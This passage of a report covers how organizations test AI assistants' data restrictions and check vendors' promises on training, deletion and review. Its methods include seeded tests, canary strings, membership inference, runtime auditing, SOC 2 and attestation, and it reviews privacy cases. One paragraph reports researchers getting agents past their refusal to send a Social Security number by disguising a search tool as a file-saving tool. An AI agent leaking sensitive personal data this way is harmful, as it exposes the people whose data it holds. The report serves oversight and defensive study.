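The last column fits the Copilot email fault fairly well. The fix had reached most affected environments 30 days after the first customer reports. If the fault was new in January, a customer who tested quarterly had about a one-in-three chance of running a test in time. If it dated from June 2025, a quarterly test of Sent Items would have found it by the end of September, almost four months before the first known report.

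Detection takes longer if the tests are unreliable. If each weekly test had a 50 percent chance of catching the fault, detection would take 10.5 days on average, with no firm upper limit.

An administrator can find faults sooner, without asking more questions, by splitting a round of tests into smaller batches. Testing ten cells every week takes as many questions as testing all 40 every four weeks. If the four affected cells are in different weekly batches, the administrator will find a fault that causes a leak every time within one week instead of four.

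An organization also needs to test immediately, rather than wait for the next scheduled test, when a new surface is released, when it receives notice that a setting will change, or when it changes its own policy. These extra tests usually involve few cells, so they take little work.

Retention limits need a different testing schedule because a failure can't be detected until the limit runs out. With a 90-day limit, an administrator could create a marked conversation every week and look for each one shortly after its 90th day. The first result takes three months, but after that she gets one every week. If a conversation is missing, the product no longer displays it, but the vendor may still have copies.

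### How auditors gather evidence

NIST's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, gives auditors three methods: examine, interview and test. The table below paraphrases NIST's definitions, as reproduced in the online notes *800-53a*, and applies them to Marlow's Pricing folder.

| Method | Meaning | At Marlow Valves |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Review or observe documents, mechanisms or activities | Read the list of excluded folders and the vendor's help page |
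| Interview | Discuss the control with individuals or groups | Ask engineers which AI surfaces they use |
| Test | Operate a mechanism under specified conditions and compare its behavior with what should happen | Plant a marked file in Pricing and ask the agent about it |

Each method can find something the others miss. An auditor who reads the current help page would learn that the exclusion doesn't cover the agent. Interviews might show that half the engineers use the agent every day, or that some use a personal account the administrator doesn't know about. Neither method would uncover an enforcement failure, because the documents describe a working control and the staff believe the documents.

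Auditors can choose a basic, focused or comprehensive level for both the depth of each method and the number of items it covers. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older edition of the guide, explains that at the basic level an assessor may observe whether a mechanism seems to operate as intended, or "perhaps is configured as intended." NIST also doesn't expect an organization to use every method on every control. An auditor can therefore follow the guide and still only look at the settings in the console. Anyone relying on an audit report should find out which method the auditor used for each AI restriction, and in which cells.

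Still, correct configuration alone is not the goal. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of the guide's fifth revision, aims to find out how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome." It describes assessments as "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results," or paperwork. NIST updated the guide again in August 2025.

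### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness. The design is sound if the control would achieve its purpose when working as described, and the control operates effectively if it worked that way throughout the audit period.

A coverage gap is a flaw in a restriction's design. Marlow's exclusion had no such flaw until the agent arrived in June. An enforcement failure is a flaw in operation, as with Microsoft's rule for labeled email, which would have worked if the software had applied it in every folder.

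An auditor can judge a restriction's design from documents on a single day, but judging its operating effectiveness requires evidence from the whole audit period. A successful test in December doesn't show that the restriction worked in March. The auditor can't run the March test later, so the organization has to have run it at the time and kept the result.

A useful test record includes the date, the account and its permissions, the surface and software version, the exact question and answer, the result for the twin, and a copy of the vendor's documentation from that day. It also includes any matching audit log entry, because comparing known actions with the log also tests the log.

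Twelve clean monthly rounds of tests support the conclusion that a restriction worked on those 12 days and that no detectable fault in the cells tested lasted much longer than a month. They can't rule out a two-week failure between rounds. An auditor who needs more certainty can ask for more frequent tests or look for other evidence, such as the vendor's incident notices.

### Audit guidance for AI products

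NIST began adapting its security controls to AI in 2025. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed a series of overlays, each a selection of controls from NIST's general catalog, adjusted for one use of AI, such as generative assistants, single agents or groups of agents.

NIST planned to publish the overlays one use case at a time. In January 2026, it issued a draft outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that classify or forecast (NIST, 2026). The outline assumes an organization already has general security controls in place. Office assistants such as Copilot belong to a different overlay, so their auditors could use only the outline's general approach.

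NIST was also drafting a broader profile on AI and cybersecurity and asking for information on how to secure agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. An auditor can use an overlay to identify which controls to assess, but still has to find out where a particular product applies them.

Unofficial sources give more practical instructions. *Control 2.1*, a public playbook for financial firms, sets out eight tests for Copilot's DLP policies. The first checks that the policies exist and have the right settings. In the second, the tester uploads a document labeled "Highly Confidential" to a SharePoint site, signs in as a test user and asks Copilot to summarize it. The tester then confirms that Copilot withholds the content and that the block appears in the incident report. Under the playbook, firms should keep screenshots, configuration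 exports and incident records for seven years.

The second test doesn't include an otherwise identical document without the label for comparison, but requiring an incident record partly makes up for that. If Copilot simply didn't find the labeled document, there would presumably be no record of a block, and the test would fail.

The playbook's coverage is a bigger weakness, because it tests the label rule only on a document in SharePoint, never on a labeled email. A firm could have passed all eight tests while Copilot failed to apply the rule in Sent Items and Drafts. Firms that use the playbook should repeat its second test in every cell of their own map.

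Another of the eight tests is to sample 50 incidents from the past month and count how many were false alarms. This is useful because employees lose patience with a rule that blocks harmless work. But the sample includes only cases in which the rule detected something, so it leaves out any email the rule missed.

### Fallbacks that don't depend on the vendor's AI setting

If a test finds a leak, or the vendor's documentation doesn't cover an important case, the organization needs a restriction that would work even if the AI product failed to apply its own settings.

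The strongest restriction is to remove access to the data. Copilot can't summarize a file that the person asking can't open, whether or not a data loss prevention (DLP) rule works. A company can start by finding out what employees can open. Microsoft offers a report of a given user's permissions and a feature called restricted access control, which limits a SharePoint site to chosen people.

Changing a person's permissions to block the assistant also blocks the person. This does no harm if an employee had access to the layoff plans only by mistake. But a lawyer needs her correspondence with clients, so changing her permissions isn't a workable way to keep it from an assistant that has the same access she does. She would have to do without the assistant or keep the correspondence in a system it can't reach.

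Hiding files from search is a milder measure. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery removes chosen SharePoint sites from users' search results, which also keeps Copilot Chat from drawing on them. Employees can still open the files if they know where to look, and searches for legal purposes still work, but employees with a good reason to find a file can't search for it.

This measure also has limits as a fallback. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that Copilot can still use a sensitive document that the user has open in an application such as Word. The feature covers SharePoint sites but not mailboxes, so it would not have helped with the email fault. Two restrictions protect best when a single fault can't disable both, and this one is also a Microsoft setting, although it works by changing search instead of checking labels.

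An organization can also use a sensitivity label to block Office applications from sending an email's text to Microsoft's content services for analysis. The label is intended to keep Copilot from processing the text. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Making Sure that DLP Checks Outlook Classic Outbound Email for Sensitive Content* (2024) found that the label also turns off Outlook's warnings to people who are about to send sensitive data, because those warnings rely on the same services. A company could reduce one risk while increasing the chance that someone emails credit card numbers to a stranger.

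Client-side encryption restricts access further, and Promevo's slides recommend it for the most sensitive data in Google Workspace. The customer controls the keys, so Google's servers can't read the files they store. This prevents Google's services from summarizing the files, but also from searching their text or scanning them for malicious content. The customer may also lose access to a file if its key is lost.

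Marlow's cheapest option is probably to move Pricing out of the project folders and into a system for which the agent has no password. The few people who prepare bids would then have to sign in to a second system. To avoid this, some would eventually save copies in the project folders, where the agent could read them again. The administrator should therefore put a marked bid in the new system to check that the agent can't reach it, and occasionally search the project folders for copies of real bids.

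## How can outsiders check what a vendor does with data?

A seeded test can show whether an assistant reveals a file, but not what the vendor does with the conversation afterward. Vendors often promise business customers that they won't train models on their data, will delete it on time, won't have staff read it, and will process it in a particular region. Asking the assistant whether its vendor keeps these promises doesn't help, because a language model has no record of how its vendor handles data and may make up a plausible answer. Documentation can't settle whether the vendor keeps them either, and the October 2026 audit of 30 AI products examined only documentation.

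Outsiders do have some methods, but most are better at catching a broken promise than at confirming that a vendor has kept one.

### What a chatbot's web traffic reveals

A customer can record the data that leaves a browser. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues did this for the websites of 20 popular AI chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* (2026). They opened a new account on each site, entered the prompt "pregnancy test near me" in Chrome, and recorded the traffic until the answer was complete. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the tester's name and email, including compressed and scrambled versions.

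| What the website did | Chatbots, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Shared information with at least one outside company | 17 |
| Contacted an outside analytics service | 17 |
| Contacted an outside advertising service | 12 |
| Sent out the chat's address or identifier | 15 |
| Sent readable text from the prompt and answer to Microsoft Clarity | 3 |

Clarity is a session replay service, which lets a website's owner watch what visitors saw and did. The three chatbots that sent it conversations were Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn. Their privacy policies named some outside recipients but omitted Clarity. An outsider can document a discrepancy like this without the vendor's help.

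A chat's address lets an advertiser connect several pieces of information to the same chat, though it usually doesn't contain the conversation. If the chat is shareable, someone with the address may also be able to read it. Mireshghallah and Li cite a case in which public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok.

Seven of the chatbots had a private mode. In that mode, the researchers saw contact with only three outside companies and found no names, emails or conversation content in the traffic. But they started recording only when the private chat began, so they could have missed data sent while the ordinary page was loading. That is when Claude's website sent the user's name and email to Intercom, a customer support service.

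The study covered one short conversation per mode on consumer websites, so it doesn't describe mobile apps or business accounts. Traffic measurement also can't show whether a vendor passes data on from its own servers, because the browser isn't involved in that transfer. Microsoft's consumer Copilot sent its Clarity analytics data through Microsoft's own web address, and ChatGPT sent data with fields related to two other analytics services, Datadog and Statsig, to chatgpt.com.

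Outsiders can learn little from network traffic about where a vendor processes data, because the first server may only relay the request. Timing can't rule out a distant data center, because an assistant often takes several hundred milliseconds to start answering, and a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under 100 milliseconds.

### Checking an agent against a privacy policy

An AI agent may send data to many services during one task. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, built a tool that compares this activity with a privacy policy as the agent works:

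1. Several language models read the policy separately. For each type of data, they list how the company collects it, why it uses it, who receives it and how long the company keeps it.
2. The tool merges entries based on the same passage and keeps those that enough of the models found.
3. While the agent runs, a program on the user's machine looks for personal data in the messages between the user, the agent, the language model and outside tools.
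4. AudAgent labels each item it finds. The labels record whether the user supplied it directly, whether the task needed it, which service received it, and how much time has passed since the agent collected it.
5. It matches specific terms with general ones, so that an "email address" counts as "contact information."
6. It checks each collection, use and disclosure against the rules. If one breaks a rule, AudAgent flags it and can also block it.

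The vote in step 2 is meant to catch misreadings. If four models are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, an entry that three of them support has a 94 percent chance of being correct. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower. When four models read Anthropic's policy, Claude listed 12 types of data and Gemini listed seven. At least three models supported each of ten types.

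In one trial, the researchers asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details, with an added rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. The agent put the friend's address into a web search, and AudAgent flagged it.

In another test, the researchers asked four agents to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to enter it into a web search tool. The researchers then disguised the search tool as one that saved files. The agents based on Claude and Gemini used the disguised tool without a warning, the one based on DeepSeek asked for confirmation first, and only the one based on GPT-4o refused. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

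None of the four providers' privacy policies specifically protected Social Security numbers, so checking against the policies alone could have missed the problem. AudAgent covers this case with its own rule against collecting or disclosing the numbers.

AudAgent can't check what happens on a vendor's servers, and its design assumes that the model provider and the outside tools behave as expected. If an agent collects an email address, sends a message through Gmail and finishes in three seconds, AudAgent records a retention period of three seconds, even if the model's provider keeps the address for years. AudAgent also requires the software coordinating the agent to run on the user's machine, so it could not have monitored the agent at Marlow Valves, which worked on the vendor's server.

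### Planting a random marker

Training can leave evidence in the model itself, which customers can query. The most rigorous way to look for it is to plant a random marker:

1. The customer generates 1,000 strings in the same format, such as nine-digit reference numbers.
2. The customer draws one at random and deposits a record of the list and the draw with a third party, to prove later that the choice came first.
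3. The customer puts that string into conversations or files that the vendor has promised not to use for training. The other 999 stay unused.
4. After the vendor releases a new model, the customer measures how likely the model finds each of the 1,000 strings as a continuation of the same text.
5. The customer ranks the strings and looks up the position of the planted one.

The planted string was drawn at random from 1,000 candidates. If the vendor did not train on it, the draw had no influence on the model, so the planted string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. With n candidates, its chance of ranking in the top k is at most k/n. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proves this result, which requires no knowledge of the vendor's data or training methods.

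*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains exposure, an earlier score for planted strings from privacy research. The score is highest when the planted string ranks first among the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the maximum is log₂(1,000), or about 10.

The guarantee holds only if the string can't reach the model by another route, so the customer needs to keep it unpublished and run the test from an account without access to the company's files or past chats. With that access, the assistant may retrieve the string and assign it a high probability for that reason.

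Even a valid first-place result doesn't show how the string got into the training data. An employee may have pasted the text into a personal account, or sent feedback that overrode the opt-out. Planting a different string on each surface would narrow down the source, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm. With 20 strings, the probability that at least one ranks first by luck is about 2 percent.

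### Why ordinary membership inference gives no such guarantee

Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether its training data included a given text. The tester usually takes an existing text, such as last year's bid, and checks whether the model predicts it unusually well. To know what is unusual, the tester would need to compare the model with one trained in the same way but without that text. The vendor doesn't provide such a model, and training one would be far too expensive for a customer, even if the customer knew the vendor's methods.

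Testers therefore compare the text with documents the model can't have seen, such as those written after its training ended. The newer documents may differ in subject or style, and that alone may make them harder for the model to predict.

Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can also mislead. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from options that included Leo Osborne. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites use the name. A random reference number avoids this problem if nobody discusses it.

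The choice of comparison texts can considerably change the results of tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers often report the probability that a test gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) reports 0.83 for a small set of famous sentences compared with slightly edited versions. With the same model and the same famous sentences, the figure rose to 0.94 when the comparison texts were newly composed prose.

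Training on similar documents can also look like training on the document itself. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, added scientific papers to a model's training data and held back comparable ones. The held-back papers also became more predictable to the model, and this gain was nearly twice the extra gain from including a particular paper. If a new model seems to have been trained on Marlow's bids, the vendor may have trained it only on other manufacturers' bids.

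### Why text seen once may leave no trace

A random marker keeps false alarms rare but may fail to detect real training. Banaei and colleagues measured how much evidence a document leaves in a model. They reran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, after inserting 7,814 documents, each chosen by coin toss from a matched pair. The original run, released by the model's developer, provided the comparison model that outsiders normally lack.

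Even with this nearly ideal comparison, the test caught only 3.8 percent of documents that the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Repetition helped a great deal, as the results for scientific papers show:

| Times the model saw the paper | Share of papers caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage had lost at least 79 percent of their peak measured effect by the end.

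Nik Khah found even less evidence. For ordinary sentences from novels, his test did no better when the training data contained hundreds of copies than when it contained fewer than ten. The two results are compatible because he tested single sentences of 10 to 16 words without a comparison model, which customers also lack, while Banaei and colleagues tested whole documents with one.

Research from 2025 supports this. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* reports a score of 0.68 for a model trained on web text. *How much do language models memorize?* found that the average text becomes harder to detect as the training data grows relative to the model, and that the test starts to fail beyond a certain size.

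A weak test provides limited evidence whichever result it gives. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the vendor trains on opted-out data, and that a marker would rank first 5 percent of the time if the vendor did. By Bayes' rule, a first-place result raises the customer's estimate to about 34 percent, well short of proof. Any other result leaves it at about 1 percent.

Planting more markers makes training easier to detect, because weak signals add up. Banaei and colleagues estimated that 13 matched pairs would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting training on a whole collection, again with their ideal comparison model. A customer could similarly plant 20 strings, each drawn from its own list. If the vendor had not trained on the strings, 15 or more would land in the top half of their lists only about 2 percent of the time.

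### Markers for later stages of training

Vendors may use customers' conversations to fine-tune an existing model rather than to build a new one. Fine-tuning uses less data, so a marker can make up a larger share of it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that hides invisible characters in documents as pairs of a cue and a reply. A tester enters the cue and checks whether the model produces the reply. The method limits false alarms and worked when marked documents made up as little as 0.25 percent of the data. If a vendor fine-tuned on a million conversations, one customer would have to supply 2,500 marked conversations to reach that share. A vendor could also erase the markers by removing invisible characters.

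Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, leaves even less text to find. In *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), random text markers scored 0.54, barely better than chance. The researchers therefore tested for a learned behavior instead. They put a rare trigger in documents and gave better ratings to answers that included a distinctive pattern, such as a series of emojis. If the vendor trained on the documents and ratings together, the trigger should later make that pattern more likely.

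This test caught 67 percent of the models trained in violation of the rule, but it also flagged up to 10 percent of the compliant ones. The planted examples made up 1 percent of the training data, or about 310 to 1,440 rated conversations in datasets of the size the researchers cite. The signal disappeared when planted examples made up less than 0.1 percent of the data.

A customer would have trouble using the method on a real vendor. The researchers set their threshold with 50 models they knew were compliant, and an outsider has no such models. The test also depends on submitting ratings, and doing so can override a consumer's opt-out.

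### Why access to token probabilities matters

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. If the vendor's programming interface returns these probabilities, a tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to a planted string, even if the model never writes it.

Without token probabilities, the tester has to wait for the model to write the string. A model that hasn't been trained on a particular nine-digit number has about a one in a billion chance of producing it. If training made the number 100 times likelier, the model would still write it only about once in ten million attempts. With token probabilities, the tester could detect the same change by scoring 1,000 strings.

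Vendors increasingly withhold token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google stopped providing them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. The probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models," according to an error message quoted in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* Vendors have some reason for caution, since researchers have used such outputs to uncover proprietary details of models.

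*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs only the model's visible output. It checks whether showing the model related documents helps it predict the next word. Related documents help more when the text is unfamiliar than when the model has memorized it. On 11 open models, the test distinguished collections in the training data from others with a score of 0.95.

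The test did not work nearly as well on commercial models in November 2026. The two Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. For two DeepSeek models and one Kimi model, the results did not clearly separate text the models had probably seen from recent text. The test also requires an option to write the start of the model's answer, which some vendors have removed from newer models. A vendor could also disrupt the test by slightly altering outputs.

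Marlow's administrator would therefore have little chance of detecting that the vendor had trained on her agent's transcripts. A vendor could make detection more likely by giving auditors token probabilities under a confidentiality agreement.

### Deletion and human review

Outsiders can see even less evidence of deletion and human review. A customer can see only that a conversation has disappeared from the product, and the vendor's deletion promise may allow for delays. In autumn 2025, Mireshghallah and Li reported that deletion at Google could take up to two months and that encrypted backups could last up to six months. A customer who needs deletion within 30 days should ask whether the vendor also deletes backups in that time.

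A customer can look for signs of human review by putting a unique web link in a conversation and monitoring whether anyone opens it. However, a visit could come from a security scanner, and a reviewer may read the conversation without clicking the link. Properly checking a vendor's promise about human review requires access to the vendor's records.

### What a SOC 2 Type II report covers

Most customers see those records only through an independent auditor. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets SOC 2, a standard for such audits. A Type I report assesses the design of a vendor's controls on a particular date. A Type II report also assesses how well the controls worked over a period, often six to 12 months. It describes the system, the controls, the auditor's tests and any failures the auditor found.

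A vendor decides which products its SOC 2 report covers. The report must cover security, but the vendor can choose whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor can therefore have a clean report that doesn't cover model training. Customers should check the report's list of tests for a control that keeps opted-out data out of training, instead of relying on the SOC 2 logo.

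Auditors usually test samples. If an auditor checks 25 deletion requests and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The auditor can also sample only from systems they know about. If Marlow's vendor had left its new transcript store off the inventory it gave the auditor, every sampled record could have passed while the transcripts were used for training.

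An audit report may not cover a new product because the vendor left it out, as OpenAI did with its Atlas browser, or because it launched after the audit period. If a product launches the day after the period ends, the next audit covers a full year, and the report takes two months to write, customers will wait 14 months for the first report on that product. Vendors sometimes issue bridge letters for the months between reports, but these are the vendors' own statements, not auditors' findings.

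A vendor may also run its product on another company's cloud or use another company's model. If the report excludes that company's controls, the customer needs a second report. This matters when a vendor promises to keep data in a particular region, because the model provider may process requests outside the region where the vendor stores files.

### What audit rights add

A contractual right to audit lets a customer ask about its own data instead of relying on an auditor's sample. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires contracts with companies that process personal data on a customer's behalf to allow audits and inspections by the customer or an auditor it chooses. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires more extensive rights in financial firms' contracts for critical or important services.

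Planted records make these rights more useful. A customer could give the auditor the identifiers of 20 marked conversations and request specific evidence:

- a search of the training datasets for the markers, and the code that filters out opted-out customers;
- the deletion record for each conversation in the main database, search indexes and backups;
- a list of the employees and contractors who opened it;
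- the data centers that processed it, including any run by subcontractors.

Searching the training data is a far more sensitive test than querying the finished model, because it can find a string that appears only once. But the auditor still depends on the vendor to identify every dataset and copy.

Vendors often offer a SOC 2 report first and limit inspections to once a year, after written notice and at the customer's expense. They have to protect other customers' data and can't host thousands of separate inspections. A company of Marlow's size may have little power to negotiate better terms, but several customers could share the cost of an auditor.

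### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a customer's device check which software a server is running before sending it any data. A security chip in the server computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the server's operator can't easily copy. The device then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or computer. As Apple describes it, the system works as follows:

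1. Apple records the fingerprint of each software release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and makes the software available for researchers to inspect.
2. A server proves with its signed fingerprint that it is running one of those releases.
3. The user's device checks the proof against the log and encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it.
4. The server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes the data. The software has no remote login for administrators and can send out only certain predefined logs.

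If researchers confirm that the software behaves this way, users have strong evidence for three of the four promises. When a server keeps no copy of a request, the vendor can't train on it, staff can't read it later, and there is nothing to delete on a schedule. The device also makes this check before every request, which an audit does not do.

The evidence still depends on the chip and the software. Apple designs both, so users have to trust that its chips correctly report which software is running. Attestation identifies the software but does not prove that it is free of bugs, which researchers may overlook. It also does not prove where the software is running, because the same release has the same fingerprint in Ireland and in Texas. Attestation covers only data that stays inside the system, which excludes requests sent to ChatGPT through an option Apple added in December 2024.

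Deleting everything after each request also limits what a product can do. An agent with long-term memory has to store data, and a vendor can't investigate past abuse in conversations it no longer has. If a product does store data, attestation could show which software can access it, but customers would still need evidence about how long the vendor keeps it.

### Matching methods to promises

The table shows how far each method can test each promise.

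| Method | No training | Deletion on time | No human review | One region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic measurement | No | No | No | Shows only the first server |
| Runtime auditing | No | No | No | Shows only which services receive data |
| Random markers | Can catch a violation, but a clean result proves little | No | No | No |
| SOC 2 Type II report | If the report tests a control for it | If tested, usually by sample | If tested, usually by sample | If tested and subcontractors are included |
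| Audit rights | Can search the datasets the vendor discloses | Can check known copies and backups | Can check access records | Can check processing records |
| Hardware attestation | Strong if the software keeps no data | Strong if the software keeps no data | Strong if the software gives staff no access | No |

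## Who is responsible when a control does not work?

Legal responsibility depends mostly on what each party has promised. A vendor is responsible for what it tells customers a control does. An organization is responsible for what it tells its own customers and website visitors, even if it relies on another company's software to keep those promises. The leading cases concern consumer apps and websites. No published decision from 2026 or earlier appears to address an administrator's setting in a workplace AI product.

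### Everalbum's face recognition setting

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017, the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later accused Everalbum of misrepresenting both this feature and the deletion of photos.

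The FTC's *Complaint* quotes a July 2018 help page where Everalbum told users that turning on face recognition gave the company permission to use the faces in their photos. For most users, the feature was already on by default, and until April 2019 only people in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union could turn it off. When Everalbum let everyone choose, about a quarter of the roughly 300,000 users who answered said no to face recognition.

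Everalbum also told users that deactivating an account would permanently delete its photos. According to the complaint, until at least October 2019 the company kept the photos of everyone who deactivated an account.

The FTC brought the case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. It argued that Everalbum had described a choice that most users did not have, not that an app must have an off switch for face recognition.

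Everalbum settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC announced the terms in January 2021 and finalized them that May. Everalbum had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, the facial data of users who had not consented, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The requirement to delete models matters for training opt-outs because a company may be unable to remove one person's data from a model it has already trained.

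### Google's tracking switch

*Rodriguez v. Google* concerned a switch in Google accounts called supplemental Web & App Activity. Users who turned it off expected Google to stop collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. Google kept collecting the data through analytics code in those apps, but in anonymized form and outside users' accounts.

Google argued that users had consented because it had told them they could control what was saved "in your Google Account," and they could have inferred that the switch did not control data saved elsewhere. In this report's terms, Google was claiming that it had disclosed a coverage gap by implication.

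The jury rejected that defense in September 2025. It found Google liable for invasion of privacy under the California Constitution and for intrusion upon seclusion, a claim about highly offensive intrusions into private matters. It cleared Google of violating a state law on computer access. The jury awarded $425,651,947, about $4 for each of the 98 million class members. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* quotes the jury's foreperson as saying the consent language "should be a little more obvious."

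The plaintiffs then asked for $2.36 billion of Google's profits and an injunction. The injunction would have required Google to stop collecting the data, delete what it had, and destroy any algorithms and models it had built or changed with that data. Judge Richard Seeborg denied both requests in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026). He held that collecting the data was not unlawful in itself and that the violation came from Google's misrepresentations about it.

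By then, the top of Google's activity controls page stated that Google can collect data not associated with an account "regardless of these settings." Seeborg found that this addition fixed the main problem, because users no longer had to infer the limit from what Google had left unsaid. He also declined to order deletion, reasoning that the damages already covered Google's continued use of the data.

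The ruling shows that a successful deception case may change a product very little. A vendor can make its documentation match its software by changing either one. Google changed the documentation, and people who turn the switch off still can't stop the collection. Everalbum's users got a stronger remedy, but through a settlement, so the case does not establish that a court would order a company to destroy its models.

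In late August 2026, Seeborg denied Google's request for judgment in its favor and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). Google had argued that collecting de-identified data can't be highly offensive, citing an appeals court ruling for Microsoft in a case about similar analytics. According to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026), Seeborg replied that the content of the data can't be separated from Google's statement that it would not collect it, and that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading anyone.

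Google has appealed, as MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported on September 23. The verdict stands unless the appeals court overturns it.

### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

Everalbum and Google got into trouble over statements that were inaccurate when users read them. A vendor can also make an accurate statement and change its practices later. In a blog post on February 13, 2024, the FTC warned AI companies that they may break the law if they start using consumers' data more freely, for example to train AI, and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms or privacy policy (quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024).

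The FTC cited its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The agency had accused Gateway of changing its privacy policy to share customers' data with other companies without notifying customers or getting their consent.

The FTC's warning would not cover every scope change. GitHub announced its new defaults about a month ahead, so they would be hard to call surreptitious. Microsoft's revised notice about Researcher and Analyst did not identify what had changed, but it concerned which AI agents employees could use, not a new use of their data. The closest match is Marlow's retention limit, which the fictional vendor narrowed with only an edit to a help page, but the FTC wrote about consumers, and Marlow is a business customer.

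The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) may no longer reflect the agency's position, since its leadership has changed since 2024 and a blog post does not bind it. The FTC's search site lists the post, but that does not show that the current commissioners agree with it. The ban on deceptive practices remains in force, so a vendor would take a risk by treating the warning as obsolete. Still, customers can't count on the agency to bring such a case.

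### Businesses that relied on a vendor's tool

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information. Many businesses handle these opt-outs with software from a specialist vendor. Two actions in 2025 concerned opt-outs that did not work.

The clothing retailer Todd Snyder told visitors to its website that they could opt out through a cookie preferences center. Baker Botts' *California Privacy Protection Agency Enters Stipulated Final Order Regarding DSAR Process* reports that for 40 days in late 2023, the consent banner appeared and instantly vanished, so nobody could use it. The site also failed to process opt-out signals that some visitors' browsers sent automatically. Separately, the company required a photograph of the visitor holding an identity document before it would process an opt-out, although the law does not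 allow businesses to require verification for such requests.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted a settlement with Todd Snyder in its *Order of Decision* (May 1, 2025). The company agreed to pay $345,178, stop requiring verification for opt-outs, train its staff, and monitor whether its opt-out methods work.

The agency reasoned that the company would have found the failure if it had monitored its own website. Instead, it had relied on outside tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation." The law firm Hunton quotes the agency's head of enforcement, Michael Macko, as saying that "the buck stops with the businesses that use them."

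The agency alleged that the tool was improperly configured, and anyone who loaded the page could have seen the banner disappear. The case therefore does not settle who is responsible when a customer configures an AI tool correctly but a hidden fault in the vendor's software stops the setting from working, as happened with Copilot and confidential email.

Healthline Media, which publishes health information online, paid $1.55 million to settle similar allegations by California's attorney general. Goodwin's *CA AG’s $1.55M Healthline Settlement* (2025) lists allegations that opt-outs from targeted advertising were ineffective and that vendor contracts did not comply with the law. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that Healthline admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement requires regular testing of the opt-outs and reviews of the contracts.

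One claim went beyond broken opt-outs. The data Healthline shared included the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular diagnosis. Its privacy policy disclosed that it gave information to other companies for advertising. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the attorney general alleged that the sharing was still unlawful because consumers would not have expected it. On that theory, accurate documentation doesn't always protect a company whose customers reasonably expect something else.

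Holland & Knight also observe that regulators increasingly run technical tests to see whether opt-outs work. A regulator can test opt-outs on a public website without the company's help, so a business that doesn't test its own may first hear of a failure from an investigator.

### Controllers and processors in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant is normally the controller for the personal data they enter, and the vendor is normally the processor.

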